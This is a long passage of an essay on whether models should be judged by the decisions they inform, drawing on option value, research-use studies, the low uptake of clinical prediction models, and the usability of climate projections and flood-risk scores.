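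The practical argument for leaving the decision open is that it saves work. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes research on "omniprediction", in which developers train one predictor to serve many users with different losses instead of training a new model for each decision. The predictor also stays useful if a user's stakes change. If the price of barriers rises, a town can apply a new threshold to an old probability, but it would have to rebuild a model tuned to give a yes or no at the old threshold. Forecasters who defend AI forecasting as a public good make much the same argument.

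### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when a step is hard to reverse, that alone can be a reason to wait if there is a chance of learning more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version of their model, which has a tract of land, two periods, and a development that nobody can undo.

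Suppose the town could drain a marsh and farm it. Farming would earn 1 in the first period. In the second, the farm will be worth either 12 more than the marsh or 8 less, with equal probability, and the town will know which by then. Draining now has an expected value of 1 + 2 = 3. If the town waits but still decides on today's averages, it drains in the second period and expects 2. If it waits and uses what it has learned, it drains only in the good case and expects half of 12, or 6. So the town should wait, even though a comparison of averages favours draining now.

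The gap between 6 and 2 is the option value, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea tied to risk aversion. It equals the value of information to a town that has already decided to hold off, which is the average payoff if the town learns before choosing minus the best average payoff if it chooses without learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes this from the value of information in the decision as a whole. That value is 6 minus 3, or 3, because without the prospect of learning the town would have drained the marsh immediately and expected 3.

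Fisher stresses that postponing is worth something only if the town learns by waiting, and that the information is worth something only if the marsh is still there when it arrives. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the same conditions: uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. Officials who defend a government pilot as a way of keeping options open need all three to hold.

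Option value is an easier standard for a builder to meet than the strict test. Someone has to identify the step that cannot be undone and the date when it might happen, but doesn't have to know whether the marsh will become a farm, a reserve or a reservoir. A study can still fail this test. If farming would earn 5 in the first period, draining now would bring 7 and waiting only 6, so the town should drain even if a study would later give a perfect answer. Waiting can also be irreversible, as when a pollutant builds up while officials wait for better data.

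### Findings that change the question

The American sociologist Carol Weiss studied what officials do with research. *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on a talk she gave, mentions six empirical studies, the earliest a 1970s survey of mental health officials, administrators and researchers. Weiss concluded in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find an answer to it. Conaway, who has spent her career linking research and policy, writes in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* that she thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use, in which a finding settles a particular choice.

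Weiss also doubted that there is always a decision for research to inform. An organisation may hire certain people, follow a precedent or improvise, and find later that it has a policy. The people involved would not have asked for a model, because they did not think they were deciding anything. They act on what they already know, so a study can influence them only by changing what they know beforehand.

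The calculation has a gap because it values information only relative to options already listed. Suppose a study of old floods finds that much of the 25 million in damage comes from one substation in a basement. Moving it would cost 2 million and reduce the loss from a flood to 15 million. The council's expected loss, including the cost of the move, falls from 7.5 million to 6.5 million, even though its estimate of the chance of a flood hasn't changed. If the council had done the calculation before anyone thought of moving the substation, it would have valued the study at zero.

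Conceptual use still produces its value through choices. The study is worth 1 because the council moves the substation. If it had only left the councillors feeling better informed, they would have gained nothing of value under the formula or in a taxpayer's view. Weiss's findings describe how officials use research but don't show that it improves their decisions. A misleading study can change how people see a problem as easily as a sound one. In a 1979 article summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss warned that the picture of research gradually enlightening government has "a comforting quality".

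The use of research is also hard to measure. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls "use" elusive, and contrasts a CIA psychologist trying to understand what turns an angry, unemployed teenager into a terrorist with a RAND economist designing a trial of class sizes. Theories of research use also miss some of what officials value. According to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use*, policymakers often mentioned that research had improved debate and helped people reach a compromise, a benefit that only one of the theories had included.

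None of this shows that studies without a decision in mind are better than studies with one. A flood study commissioned to settle the barrier question could have found the substation too. To show that open-ended studies are better at changing how people think, someone would need to compare them with decision-focused studies of similar cost.

Evaluation researchers also recognise symbolic use, in which people use a finding to justify or display a choice they have already made. Alkin and King, in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, describe a later addition, "process use", meaning what people gain by taking part in an evaluation. That benefit does fall outside the test, because people can gain it whatever the results are. The officials Hubbard questioned about computer security gained something like this before he measured anything. But a builder who justifies a model this way should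 compare it with cheaper ways of getting the same people to think, such as a few well-run meetings.

### Knowledge for its own sake

Skyrms opens his paper by asking why it is better to know something than nothing. He first suggests that knowledge may be an end in itself, then turns to decisions. Statisticians have mostly focused on decisions too. Kyburg writes in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities* that the founders of both the Bayesian and the standard approach to statistics deliberately regarded their theories as theories of rational behaviour. The main exception was R. A. Fisher, who disparaged statistical decision theory.

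The decision-relevance test leaves out the value of knowledge for its own sake. People who live beside a river may reasonably want to understand why it floods, even if no decision about a flood barrier ever depends on the answer. A decision analyst could include this value by counting understanding as a consequence, alongside money and safety. But then every model that teaches anyone anything would pass the test, and the only remaining question would be how much people are willing to pay for it.

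The argument that a model is worth building for the knowledge it adds suits some models better than others. Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), a study of incentives, distinguishes foreknowledge, which is early news of something everyone will find out anyway, from discovery, which is finding out something that would stay unknown unless somebody investigated. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is foreknowledge, and finding out the properties of a material is discovery. If nobody acts on a forecast of this winter's flood, people only learn a few months early what the whole town will know by spring. A model of how the catchment works can give people an understanding they would not otherwise have had. So the argument is weakest for pure forecasts. It is also an odd defence of a model that was sold to a council as a planning tool, because such a tool is meant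 to inform decisions.

### How much the wider test can reject

All of these arguments, except those from process use and the value of knowledge for itself, still link information to choice. They only drop the requirement to name the choice in advance. Whether any of the test remains depends on what replaces that requirement.

Almost every model passes the test of decision relevance if its builder only has to show that some conceivable person could use it. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Even Claude Shannon's measure, which Howard thought too remote from real choices, is valid in this sense. It equals the value of news to a bettor whose payoff is based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Any result that shifts this bettor's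 beliefs has value to them, so the test would reject only models whose results could not change anyone's beliefs.

A more useful replacement is to estimate how many decisions the model might serve and how close those decisions are likely to be. Suppose the engineers do not know which towns will use their flood models. They assume that each town has a 0.3 chance of a flood, would lose 25 in one, and is equally likely to face any price of protection from 0 to 25. Averaged over such towns, the river model is worth about 0.84 per town each winter and the rainfall model about 0.02. If the river model costs 3, it pays for itself in one winter when four towns use it. The rainfall model would need 45 towns even if it cost only 1.

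So the wider test can reject a model, as long as the builder commits to numbers that others can dispute. It also makes the value to a named user a minimum for the model's total value. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first is equivalent to the second with a separate decision added. So when users do not affect one another, unnamed decisions can only add to the model's value.

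A model can only help with unforeseen decisions that arise while it is still valid. This winter's flood forecast is no use next winter, but the gauge records behind it may be useful for decades. Unknown future users are therefore a much more convincing reason to collect data or build general-purpose models than to make one-off predictions.

### When more information does harm

Good's proof concerns one person, whose gathering of information changes nothing except their own beliefs. Skyrms illustrates what can go wrong with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is useless when it is needed. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, but only until they find out who the villain is. The reader is right to refuse that information even though it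 is free.

Public forecasts can do more serious harm by destroying insurance. Suppose two farmers work opposite banks of a river that floods exactly one bank each winter, with equal chances. A farmer earns 100 if their own bank stays dry and 36 if it floods. In autumn they can agree to share their earnings, which guarantees each of them 68. If a free, perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer on the dry bank has no reason to share, so before the forecast each farmer faces an even chance of 100 or 36. If they value an income at its square root, that gamble is worth the same to them as a certain 64, so the forecast leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent of 4.

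Hirshleifer showed that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to say nothing until they had finished trading. A forecast that comes out after the farmers have signed does no damage. If an earlier forecast let the farmer on the wet bank move a herd to safety, the saving might be worth more than the lost insurance. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, found conditions in which better information makes everyone in a competitive market worse off. *The Two Faces of Information* works out when the loss of insurance outweighs how much public news helps people protect themselves.

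Hirshleifer's paper also contains an awkward result for the strict test. In his example, identical traders own claims on future corn, which will be plentiful or scarce. If only one trader learns which it will be, that trader can raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by trading on the news. If everyone learns it, prices change but consumption doesn't, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The private forecast doesn't increase the amount of corn, so the trader's gain comes from the other traders. Such a forecast could have a named user, a real choice and a gain well above its cost. It would then pass all six steps, even though the community's labour had only moved corn from one owner to another.

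Other people may also react to someone having a forecast. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Good's guarantee breaks down in strategic settings, where people's actions can change the probabilities of the states of the world. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* similarly argues that acquiring information publicly can change its value. Suppose a dam operator upstream hears that the town has the river model, assumes that the town can now protect itself, and releases more water. If that raises the chance of flood from 0.3 to 0.5, the town's expected loss with the model is 7.5, the same as it was without one. If the chance rises any further, the town is worse off. It should still read the model, given what the operator is doing, but it would have done better if the operator had not known about the model.

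The most common harm comes from readers who mistake a precise output for a reliable one. If a rainfall warning justifies a flood probability of about 35% but the software displays 45.2%, the council will build after every warning and, as before, end up worse off than with no model. It can't tell from the figure that the estimate is too high. A developer who knows the council can explain how often the model is wrong, but one who publishes for unknown users has to rely on the number being right, so calibration matters most for models with no named decision.

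Information can also harm users who distrust single numbers. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers people who hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst case in that range. Free information can leave them worse off if they have to act on it, but not if they can ignore it. A council may have little practical freedom to ignore a published warning, since voters will want to know why it did so if a flood follows.

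## What happens to medical prediction models after publication

Defenders of open-ended modelling say that a use often turns up later. Medicine is a good place to check this, because researchers there have counted the prediction models and followed some of them for years. Most researchers in the field believe that few clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk, ever reach a clinic. Supporters of the decision-relevance test can take this as evidence that people keep building the wrong models, but a model can also go unused when there was a real decision for it to inform.

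### A quarter of a million articles

Nobody has a list of all the models, so Arshi, Smits and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated the total from a sample. They searched two medical databases for the years 1995 to 2020 and found 5,727,643 records, most of them irrelevant. They screened 410 randomly chosen records from each year by hand, 10,660 in all, and found 222 articles that presented a new model for predicting an individual's health from several variables. Of these, 109 used regression, the traditional statistical technique, and 113 used other methods, such as machine learning.

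Later years have more records, and a larger share of them are about models, so the team weighted each year's share by the number of records from that year. This gave 147,714 such articles (95% confidence interval 125,201 to 170,226), compared with about 121,000 if the share were the same in every year. The team then assumed steady growth and extended the trend back to 1950 and forward to 2024, which gave 248,431, so about 40% of the headline figure comes from years they did not sample.

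This estimate counts articles, and one article can present several models or update an old one. The search terms date from before machine learning became popular, so the team suggests treating the estimate as a lower bound. They used the same method to estimate that about 36,000 articles between 1995 and 2020 tested a model on new patients, roughly one for every four that presented a model.

### Following 109 articles

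The same researchers then followed up the 109 regression articles in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025). They searched 5,821 later publications that cited the articles, up to February 2022, for external validation (testing a model on a different population or a later period) and impact assessment (finding out whether using the model improves care).

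| What happened | Articles out of 109 |
|---|---|
| External validation in the original article | 14 |
| External validation later | 18 |
| Either of these | 25 |
| Mention in a clinical guideline or consensus statement | 9 |
| Positive recommendation in one | 4 |
| Impact assessment | 1 |

The only model with any impact assessments had two, published six and eight years after the original article. Both reported better outcomes, but neither was a controlled experiment. Some of the 109 articles were only a year or two old when the search ended. After adjusting for this, the team estimated a 16% chance of external validation within ten years and a 1% chance of impact assessment. In earlier tests, citation searches found between 20% and 54% of relevant studies, so the share of models with a validation may be well above 17%. Impact assessment would be rare even if the search had found only a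 fifth of the studies.

The team also emailed up to five authors per article to ask whether the model had been used consistently in clinical care. They received replies for 34 articles, 17 of which reported use outside research. The median model was in use at five sites, though a quarter were in use at 347 or more. Only 4 of the 17 models had an external validation after publication and 2 had one in the original article, so at least 11 had none. None had an impact assessment.

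The survey got no reply about the other 75 articles. If none of their models is in use, the share in use is 17 out of 109, or 16%. If all of them are, it is 84%. The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, because authors whose model is in use have more reason to answer a survey about it. Arshi and colleagues add that some authors may exaggerate, while others may not know how widely doctors use their model. They found that the articles with and without replies were similar in methods, validation and accuracy. This is weak evidence that their models are used at similar rates, since validated models were not clearly more likely to be in use. Their estimated odds of use were 2.7 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 22.

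In *All models are wrong and yours are useless*, Markowetz (2024) offers to bet any reader who has built a clinical model that it is useless, because "almost none of these tools ever help anyone". If the authors' replies are right, at least one model in six has been used, more than that remark suggests. But the 109 articles include only one impact assessment, so nobody knows how many of the models in use help patients.

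### Use without evidence

Many published models are never used, while doctors use others that have no published evidence of working outside the hospital where they were built. A hospital that feels bound to act on an untested risk score can end up worse off than with no score, like the council that followed its rainfall model. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* (Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues, 2013) had already described both problems and called for research into why some models enter practice too early while others with evidence of cost-effectiveness never do.

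*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed only models that hospitals or clinics had put into use. It found 56, described in 37 publications. Only 27% had been externally validated, and 13% had been updated after going into use. For 17 of the 56, the publication did not mention an intended user, so judged by their publications these models fail the first step of the test, even though they were adopted. The impact assessments mostly reported better care, but many of them compared patients before and after the model was introduced, when care may have been improving anyway. Teams are also more likely to write up a successful launch than a failed one.

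*The Inclusion and Intended Use of Prediction Models in Clinical Guidelines* (de Kanter, Vernooij and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 clinical guidelines covering five conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands. Nine included a prediction model: all four on pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), three of the four on sepsis, one on lung cancer and one on preeclampsia. None of the dementia guidelines did. A doctor who suspects a clot has to decide quickly whether to order a scan. Guidelines may include models where there is a choice like this to make, but five conditions are too few to tell.

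The guidelines named nine models, which researchers had tested in 59 validation studies, far more evidence than most models have. However, the guidelines often recommended a model for a different setting, patient group or point in treatment than its developers intended, and many gave little instruction on how to use it. This can make a model worthless, as happened to the river model where floods were rare. The survey *Recommendations for prediction models in clinical practice guidelines for cardiovascular diseases* (2024) concludes that guidelines for heart disease are over-optimistic in their recommendations.

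An organisation may adopt a model for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. In *Information in Organizations as Symbol and Signal* (1981), which Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises, Martha Feldman and James March observed that organisations gather information they don't use and "ask for reports and do not read them". They attributed this partly to incentives. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, and managers who expect others to judge their decisions in hindsight want to have looked into everything. Feldman and March also argued that information is a symbol. A thick file signals that the decision-maker is competent and the decision is sound, whatever the file contains.

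A hospital might adopt a risk score for the same reason. None of the medical studies tested this, but it would help explain why so many models reach patients without validation, since an untested score looks as thorough as a tested one. A model reported as "in use" may also be one that doctors calculate and write down before treating the patient as they would have anyway, so use is weak evidence that a model was decision-relevant.

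Some information that looks unused is still worth having. Feldman and March's examples include routine monitoring, which matters only when something needs correcting. The river model changes the council's actions only in winters when it gives a warning, but those winters make it worth buying. Judging a sepsis alarm by how often it changes treatment could lead someone to reject a good one.

### Three reasons a model goes unused

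Some models predict an outcome but don't help clinicians make any decision. Markowetz, a cancer researcher at Cambridge, helped define subtypes of colon cancer in well-cited papers, but as far as he can tell nobody regularly uses these subtypes to treat patients. The subtypes differ in survival, but that difference doesn't help clinicians choose a treatment: "Some people do better and others do worse, so what?" *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* gives the lack of a decision to inform as one reason why the vast majority of published models are never used.

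In other cases there is a decision, but the model cannot change it. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) notes that an accurate model can be clinically useless if most of its predictions fall outside the range where doctors would change their decision. Doctors may also already have something as good. Markowetz cites a review that found 408 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. A doctor needs perhaps one model for each decision, so most of the 408 would go unused even if all were excellent. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* says a useful model must predict better than the alternatives, and its result must let someone make a change that helps the patient or the health system.

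Other models go unused because their quality is doubtful. In their review *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues (2026) describe twelve obstacles in context, data, design and analysis, and scientific culture. They call the state of the field poor, and want fewer but better models and more money for testing them. According to Sensible Medicine's *Prediction explainer*, a review of 606 COVID-19 models found only 7 that were potentially useful in practice. Among the 109 articles that Arshi and colleagues followed, the median model was developed with data from 305 patients, a small sample for fitting several variables at once.

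Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that external validation can't permanently establish a model's quality, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. Doctors have good reason to ignore a model that nobody has tested on patients like theirs.

Finally, a good model for a real decision can go unused because of how it is delivered. Only 37 of the 109 articles printed the full formula, and nobody else can use a model without the formula or some substitute. Models published in a usable form, such as a formula, a chart or a points score, were externally validated at about four times the rate of the others. Markowetz lists further barriers. Many models need combinations of genetic and imaging data that research collections have and ordinary hospitals don't. Medical software needs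 regulatory approval. Academics also gain more from publishing another model than from fitting an existing one into a hospital's computer system. Climate researchers face a similar gap between useful and usable information.

Predict Breast, which estimates how different treatments after surgery would affect survival from early breast cancer, avoided all three problems. It informs a choice that patients and doctors have to make, and it needs only data that almost all doctors have, such as age and tumour size. Specialists in communicating risk refined its interface, and a donation paid for its European safety certification. By early 2024, doctors around the world had used it 2.5 million times.

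### What the test would have caught

If builders had asked at the start what decision their model would inform, they would have ruled out models that informed none. They would also have ruled out some of the poor-quality ones, because they could have worked out in advance how little a small sample was worth. Arshi and colleagues similarly recommend that developers think about what doctors would do with the predictions while they are still building the model. The decision-relevance test can catch delivery problems only if the builder includes hospital software, approval and training in the full cost.

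Two of Markowetz's examples show a problem with using the decision-relevance test to choose what to fund. Major funders turned down Predict Breast because they thought it was unlikely ever to be widely used, a sensible concern that proved wrong. The breast cancer classification PAM50 was not linked to any action, and Markowetz considers it to have been useless until a later product, ProSigna, turned it into a score for recommending chemotherapy to high-risk patients. Funders who applied the decision-relevance test strictly would have rejected PAM50, and anyone counting the models in use before ProSigna would have listed it as a failure.

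A defender of open-ended modelling could therefore compare the field to drug discovery, where most candidates fail and a few successes pay for the rest. The 2.5 million uses of Predict Breast would average about ten for each of the 248,431 articles. But the comparison works only if someone sorts the good models from the bad, and researchers seldom do. Drug companies put their compounds through a known sequence of tests, whereas 84 of the 109 articles had no published external validation of any kind.

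### Data that would separate the explanations

The surveys and citation counts cannot show why a particular model went unused. Arshi and colleagues asked authors whether doctors used the model, not why they didn't, and a model can have all three problems at once. Randomised trials would give the strongest evidence of a model's effect. Usually, some groups of clinicians work with the model and others without it, and researchers compare treatments and outcomes. Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, say there are too many models to run such a trial for each. *When impact trials are not feasible* suggests cheaper methods, including interviews, case-based surveys, comparisons of decisions and before–after analyses.

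Researchers could separate the explanations by using these methods in the right order. They could begin with written cases, asking doctors how they would treat each patient. They could then give the doctors a risk figure, tell them to assume it is correct, as if it came from Howard's clairvoyant, and ask again. If hardly any doctors change treatment, a model of that risk has no decision to inform, however accurate it is.

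If the doctors change treatment, the next step is to test the real model on new patients, paying most attention to those whose risk is near the treatment threshold. A model that often puts these patients on the wrong side of the threshold has a quality problem. If the model does well and doctors still don't use it, the likely cause is delivery. Researchers could check by building the score into the patient records at randomly chosen hospitals and leaving it on a website for the rest. If use rises and treatment changes, delivery was the obstacle. If treatment stays the same despite greater use, doctors may be recording the score for show, or the written cases may have been a poor guide to what they do on a busy ward.

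None of this would show whether requiring a named decision from the start leads to more models being used. To test that, researchers could take a random set of old development articles, mark which ones named a decision and the options open to the doctor, and compare the share of models now in use in each group. If the shares were 60% for articles that named a decision and 40% for the rest, reliably detecting the difference would take about 95 replies from each group. At the response rate Arshi and colleagues got, that means contacting the teams behind roughly 600 articles, more than five times as many as they followed. Even then, models from teams that named a decision might have done better anyway, because those teams may be more careful in general.

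## Climate projections, property risk scores and seasonal forecasts

Climate scientists often justify a new projection or forecast by pointing to the planners, farmers and engineers who need to prepare for the weather, but those people often don't use it. Supporters of the decision-relevance test would conclude that nobody checked whether it would inform a decision, and defenders of open-ended modelling would ask for more time. Many social scientists who study climate information think builders and users make a model useful together, so they would say both sides overlook the most important factor, which is how much contact the two groups have during the work.

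In *Narrowing the climate information usability gap*, Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad (2012) distinguish useful information, which its producers believe people need, from usable information, which people know they can apply to a decision. In their model, whether useful information becomes usable depends on how well it fits what users think they need, how compatible it is with their existing knowledge and routines, and how much they interact with its producers.

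Routines can affect whether managers use a forecast more than its quality does. Many American water managers resisted climate forecasts because they expected more blame for a mistake if they had departed from established practice than if they had followed it. In Australia, where water was very scarce, managers feared that the public would not forgive them for ignoring a known risk. In the American southwest, researchers built climate information into the managers' own water models, but the managers kept using their established routines.

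Lemos and colleagues concede that working closely with users is expensive and hard to sustain, and that there are far more users than scientists to work with them. Most of their evidence comes from seasonal forecasts, because few researchers had studied how people use longer-term projections. Much of it also concerns what makes people use information, rather than whether using it improves their decisions. For example, a water manager who trusts a scientist may act on a poor forecast as readily as on a good one.

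### Britain's projections

The UK Climate Projections 2009 (UKCP09) gave probabilities for future changes in the climate, and the government hoped that people would plan with them. The projections cost 11 million pounds, according to Ranger and Millner (2010). In *Usable science?*, Tang and Dessai (2012) used adaptation reports, a survey and interviews to study how useful and usable the projections were for planning. For *Adaptation planning and the use of climate change projections in local government*, Lorenz, Dessai and colleagues (2016) interviewed 67 practitioners in England and Germany, most of them local officials, and read the plans that their councils had published.

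English councils used the UKCP09 climate projections largely because central government pushed them to. The government measured councils' performance on 198 indicators, one of which was planning for climate change, and trained some officials to use the projections. An employee of one regional organisation remembered councils that were sure they had to use UKCP09 but "had no idea why". Many had not yet worked out how floods and heat were already affecting them, so they couldn't tell which projected changes would matter. Councils used the projections early on to raise awareness, and often never looked at them again. One official said this was largely because the projections "don't change very much". A later government scrapped the indicators and cut council budgets.

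Supporters of the decision-relevance test would say that the councils had no list of options and no threshold, so even perfect projections would not have helped them. Lemos and her colleagues could reply that ministers had handed the projections down to councils that needed someone to help them work through their own problems. Either way, the cheapest next step for most of these councils was a record of past floods and heatwaves and what they had cost. German planners commonly use maps of how terrain, land use and buildings affect a city's current climate, which are closer to such a record than to projections.

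The government also used UKCP09 for the national risk assessment it must carry out every five years. *The role of climate models in adaptation decision-making*, a philosophical case study of UKCP09, suggests that probabilistic projections encourage organisations to reshape their adaptation strategies. That would be conceptual use, and it may be very valuable. But a council that needs its awareness raised only once could use a much simpler product. Local officials still seem to lack one. The Tyndall Centre's *Delivering climate risk data that is useful to local adaptation decision makers* reports on workshops where most of the available information proved hard to interpret and contained little about local risk. Researchers there are now testing short reports for each county.

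### When nobody asks for the forecast

Rüsenberg and Fleischhut (2026), in *A behavioral change approach to understanding true demand for future climate information*, ran four online focus groups with 24 experts on German farming and forestry who know the potential users. They asked about decadal predictions, which cover roughly the next ten years, without presupposing that anyone wanted them.

They analysed the answers with a framework from the study of behaviour change, in which people act only if they have the capability, the opportunity and the motivation. Demand is "masked" when a forester doesn't see that an uncertain prediction would help because they don't know how to use it. It is "blocked" when the forester sees the benefit but has no budget for different trees, and "unexpressed" when the forester never asks for a prediction because they don't believe predictions help. If the forester's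 present way of deciding is good enough, there is no demand.

The experts gave many examples of people acting without precise predictions. Farmers keep to a system until it stops working, and decision-makers rely on past experience or plan for the worst case. Rüsenberg and Fleischhut think these may be smart ways to act when the future is very uncertain. They also set a stricter test than decision relevance, under which true demand exists only if someone would use the information and decide better because of it.

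Masked and unexpressed demand can explain any amount of disuse, because the producers of a prediction that nobody wants can always say that people would want it if they understood it. A test would remove the obstacle for some users, for example by training one group of forestry advisers to work with decadal predictions, and then compare the trees they recommend with those recommended by an untrained group. If the recommendations are the same, that suggests there was no hidden demand. The focus groups couldn't test this, and their participants were researchers, officials and advisers speaking about farmers and foresters.

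### The end of the century and the next thirty years

Nissan and colleagues, a group of climate scientists and humanitarian specialists, think much of the problem lies with the projections themselves. In *On the use and misuse of climate change projections in international development* (2019), they object to the focus on the end of the century. Development agencies have limited money and staff, and using them on projections for 2100 leaves less for early warning systems or plans for the coming season. According to a chart in IRI's *The Use and Misuse of Climate Change Projections in Development*, a summary from the Columbia University institute where some of the group work, very few farm decisions reach more than about 30 years ahead.

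Exceptions include energy policy, irrigation reservoirs, coastal development and flood defences. Even for these, Nissan and colleagues argue, people expect too much of climate models. The models capture enough of the climate system to guide emissions cuts and broad adaptation strategies, but they can't be relied on for a particular project site or a particular decade. The spread of their results is not an accurate set of probabilities, although many products present it as one. A planner who reads such a figure as a real probability is misled in the same way as the council that saw 45.2% when the accurate figure was 35%.

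This is a problem for the view that contact with users makes information usable. Users want to know what will happen in their district in the 2040s, and producers who listen to them will be tempted to supply it. The IRI article describes this happening, with inflated demand and supply causing poor-quality local projections to proliferate. Lemos and colleagues have an answer, since they count learning about the limits of models among the benefits of contact, but it works only if producers are willing to refuse requests from the people they depend on, and sometimes from the people who pay them.

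Nissan and colleagues argue that preparing for today's droughts and storms is often the best protection against future ones, because people will feel climate change as more frequent or more intense extremes. This is persuasive for an annual crop, but less so for a port or an orchard, because people have to choose its site decades before the conditions that will determine whether it succeeds.

Interviews with 24 Australian farmers support this. Researchers showed them My Climate View, a government website with projections for the 2030s, 2050s and 2070s by place and by crop. Beforehand, the farmers mostly described long-term climate risk in vague terms, but afterwards most could name specific risks to their business. How much they could do about those risks varied. An avocado grower with forty years' experience saw a reason to start on a ten-year plan, because growers can't switch out of a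 tree crop from one year to the next. A wine grower who was already trying heat-resistant vines took the projections as a sign that this was the right approach. A sugarcane grower saw few decisions that the projections could help with.

The same kind of figure also meant different things on different farms. One livestock farmer worried about how many animals would die in a run of days above 40 degrees, while another, in a cooler district where temperatures seldom passed 30, was reassured.

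Some farmers said they trusted the projections because these matched what they already thought. That is a little worrying if the website is meant to change decisions, since projections that confirm farmers' expectations are the least likely to change what they do. The researchers did not follow up to see who acted, so the interviews are good evidence that farmers' understanding changed but weak evidence that their farming did.

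### Options that hold up in many futures

A planner who has to build something that will last sixty years, but can't get trustworthy probabilities for its future climate, can use robust decision-making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation. It starts with the options and considers probabilities late or not at all. The analyst simulates each option in a wide range of futures, looks for those in which it fails badly, and tries to improve it. The aim is an option that performs acceptably in nearly all the futures, even if it is the best in none.

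Suppose the town on the river wants a permanent flood wall. It can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall on stronger foundations that it can raise later if floods get bigger. The table gives the total cost, in millions, of construction and flood damage over the wall's life for three possible futures.

| Option | Floods stay as they are | Floods grow somewhat | Floods grow a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
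| Low wall | 12 | 25 | 60 |
| High wall | 25 | 27 | 31 |
| Low wall that can be raised | 15 | 27 | 33 |

The raisable wall is never the cheapest. But it is never more than 3 above the cheapest, whereas the low wall can be 29 above and the high wall 13. (Planning for the worst case, as the German experts say people do, would lead the town to the high wall.)

Adding the raisable wall also lowers the most a projection could be worth, which is the town's expected regret. If the three futures are equally likely and the town can build only the low wall or the high one, it should build the high one, and knowing the future for certain would be worth 5. With the raisable wall as a third option, the same knowledge is worth 2.3, and it can't be worth more than 3 whatever the probabilities are. A climate study costing 4 might therefore be worth buying if the town could build only the two fixed walls,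 but it would not be if the town could also build the raisable one.

The town still needs to know whether the chance of much bigger floods is above 10%, but it doesn't need a more exact figure. Above 10%, the raisable wall beats the low one whatever the odds of the other two futures. If the town had good evidence that the chance was 1% and that floods would otherwise stay as they are, the flexible foundations would leave it 2.7 worse off on average. If nobody had thought of much bigger floods, the low wall would have looked best in every column. Climate models are useful for listing the possible futures, even where they can't predict which one will happen. The raisable wall also depends on someone noticing that floods are growing, which river gauges can show.

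During the long droughts of the late 1990s and 2000s, Australian water managers had to decide whether to add new supplies and restrict demand. The decision depended on whether the droughts were part of a lasting drying trend, and nobody had a sound way to estimate the probability of that. According to IRI, analysts worked out how each option would perform in several plausible climates, then gave those climates different weights to see whether the preferred option changed.

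Robust decision-making also depends on judgements that are easy to miss, because someone has to choose which futures to include and how bad an acceptable result can be. A cautious analyst can make almost any expensive option look wise by including one more disaster, whereas giving each disaster a probability at least shows how seriously to take it.

### Thirteen vendors and one property

Banks need local detail because supervisors expect them to assess the risk that floods, storms and heat pose to their loans, often over the 20 to 30 years that a mortgage can last. Many banks buy the figures from specialist vendors. GARP, an association of risk managers, compared 13 vendors' results for the same properties in *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025). The results differed widely, both for the hazards and for the damage they would do. One or more vendors might rate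 a property as highly exposed to flooding while others gave it no exposure.

*The Complexity Cascade* (Kelly, 2026) explains how competent modellers reach such different results. A vendor has to model the rainfall, how much of it runs off the land, how the water moves through channels and streets, what it does to a building, and how all this changes in a warmer climate. Modellers can reasonably disagree about the choices at each step. For example, engineers' values for the roughness of a clean, straight river channel can differ by 50% or more, which alone changes the simulated flood depth. If two vendors differ by a factor of 1.5 at each of four steps, always in the same direction, their final figures differ by a factor of about five.

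GARP found that a small error in a property's location can change its flood rating, but makes far less difference for heat.

The implications for a user depend on the decision. In *A Multi-Provider Assessment of Asset-Level Flood Risk in the Banking Sector*, a study from a Singapore institute, Zhang, Perwitasari and colleagues (2026) matched Indonesian banks' loans to the power stations, mines and other sites owned by the banks' large corporate borrowers. They scored the sites with flood data from S&P, JBA and Swiss Re, and called a site high-risk for a provider if it was in the top tenth of that provider's scores.

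| What someone might want to know | What the three providers' data gave |
|---|---|
| Which sites are high-risk | Nearly 6,000 flagged by at least one provider, 391 by all three |
| Average projected loss across the system | 0.33% to 0.50% of loan books |
| Size of the largest losses | 245 to 432 million dollars from any one provider, 920 million with all three pooled |
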